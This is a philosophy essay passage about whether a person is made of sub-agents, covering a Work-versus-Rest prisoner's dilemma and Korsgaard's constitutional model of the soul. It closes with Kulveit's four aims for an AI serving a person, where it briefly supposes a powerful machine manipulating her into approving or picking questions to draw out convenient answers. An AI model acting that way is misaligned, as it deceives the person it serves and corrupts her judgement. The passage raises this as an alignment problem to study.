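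A collective's decision can hurt some members and not others, as when a city raises parking charges and only drivers pay. The parts of a person share the same money and the same body, so a smoker's illness harms that body whichever part wanted the cigarettes. The pizza committee needed a lottery in its contract because John would otherwise have gained while David lost. Two parts of a person could need such a contract only if the part itself, and not just the person, loses when it doesn't get what it wants. Separate losses are easier to find between a person at different times, since someone can enjoy smoking tonight and the illness may only affect them thirty years later.

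A shared future, on the other hand, makes some results about groups more likely to hold. Annas mentions someone who wants to write a paper and also to watch the late film. She points out that this conflict comes from the shortness of the evening and doesn't show that the person has parts. But suppose the two wishes did belong to separate agents, Work and Rest, each of which can insist or give way:

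| | Rest gives way | Rest insists |
|---|---|---|
| Work gives way | An hour's writing, then the film (3, 3) | Films all evening (0, 5) |
| Work insists | Writing all evening (5, 0) | Half-writing in front of the film (1, 1) |

The first number in each pair is Work's payoff and the second is Rest's. Each does better by insisting, whatever the other does, so they end up with the laptop open in front of the film, though both would prefer an hour of writing followed by the film. Two strangers who face this prisoner's dilemma once may have no way out, but Work and Rest will meet again tomorrow. If one breach would end their cooperation for good, insisting gains 2 tonight and loses 2 on every later evening. Both will therefore keep to the compromise as long as each evening matters at least half as much as the one before.

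A single planner who cares about work and rest would also choose the compromise, because it is better for both than trying to write while watching the film. If someone regularly and knowingly chose an option that was worse by all her own standards, conflict between rival agents would explain the pattern well, though tiredness or habit might be enough to explain it.

### Who speaks for the person

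Even if a person contains several agents, we may want to know which choices are the person's own. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard criticizes the combat model of the soul, in which reason and passion fight and the stronger one determines what happens. Korsgaard objects that this model leaves no role for the person. If the person is reason, it is unclear why passion's victory should count as her action, and if she is neither, she is only the place where they fight.

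Korsgaard finds the constitutional model in Plato. In a city, the people may ask for something, the rulers decide whether to do it, and the soldiers carry out the decision. The action is the city's because it follows the procedure laid down in the constitution. In a person, appetite proposes a drink, reason decides whether to accept, and spirit carries out the decision. The person is the whole that acts through this procedure, rather than reason alone. Similarly, a citizen can accept a law as her country's even though she voted against it.

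Sotala's account of bids in the brain is close to the combat model, since the strongest bid wins. Roelofs's description of inner conflict is closer to the constitutional model. In ordinary decisions, a person considers all her relevant desires, decides and acts. In a serious conflict, some desires keep resisting the decision, like parties that won't abide by a vote in parliament.

Korsgaard's constitutional model explains better why a person can be responsible both for resisting a drink and for giving in to one. But it depends on having the right constitution. Annas discusses Plato's oligarchic man, who plans carefully and can restrain his urges, but only because he wants to make money. His decisions follow a stable procedure that puts money first. Plato still denies that reason rules in him, because his reason doesn't choose his goals. An observer couldn't tell this from his consistency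 alone. Korsgaard's model is about which actions belong to a person, so it can be correct whether a person's parts are agents or just considerations that the person weighs.

The same question arises for anyone trying to build a machine that does what a person wants. Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI safety, has argued that a utility function may describe the subsystems of a mind better than the whole mind. He thinks that many decisions result from interactions between sub-agents, and that such interactions, like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, generally don't maximise anything. He expects people to look most like expected utility maximisers when one subsystem is in control, or when their sub-agents manage to bargain. This would explain why people seem more consistent when they exchange stocks for money than when they trade off money, free time and friendship.

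Kulveit distinguishes four things that a machine could aim at, and sees a problem with each:

- It could do what the person approves of, without asking her questions. A powerful machine might learn to manipulate her into approving.
- It could also ask her questions. By choosing them carefully, it could bring out different sub-agents and get different answers.
- It could serve her whole mind, including the way her sub-agents settle disagreements. If it worked out what she would want with more time and ability to think, some sub-agents might gain power over others.
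- It could try to do whatever she wants it to do, and work out for itself what that means. There may be no single answer.

Kulveit presented all this as a best guess. He based it partly on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and on an extension in which people act to make some of these predictions come true. One commenter objected that some versions of the extension lead to exactly the same choices as expected utility theory, so the theory alone gives no reason to expect different choices. Another asked for a quantitative version that researchers could test, and Kulveit replied that this didn't seem feasible yet. He cited psychotherapy, meditation and people who seem to act against themselves as evidence for sub-agents. Therapy reports and failures of self-control also fit a single agent, so this support is weak.

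The commenter who criticised the theory was more hopeful about the sub-agents, and thought that if a mind were a collection of agents, each with a utility function, a machine could serve it by dividing the benefits fairly between them. But a fair division depends on how many agents there are, how their utilities compare and what each would get without an agreement. Nobody yet knows how to count the parts of a person or ask what each would do alone, as we can at least do with a group of people.
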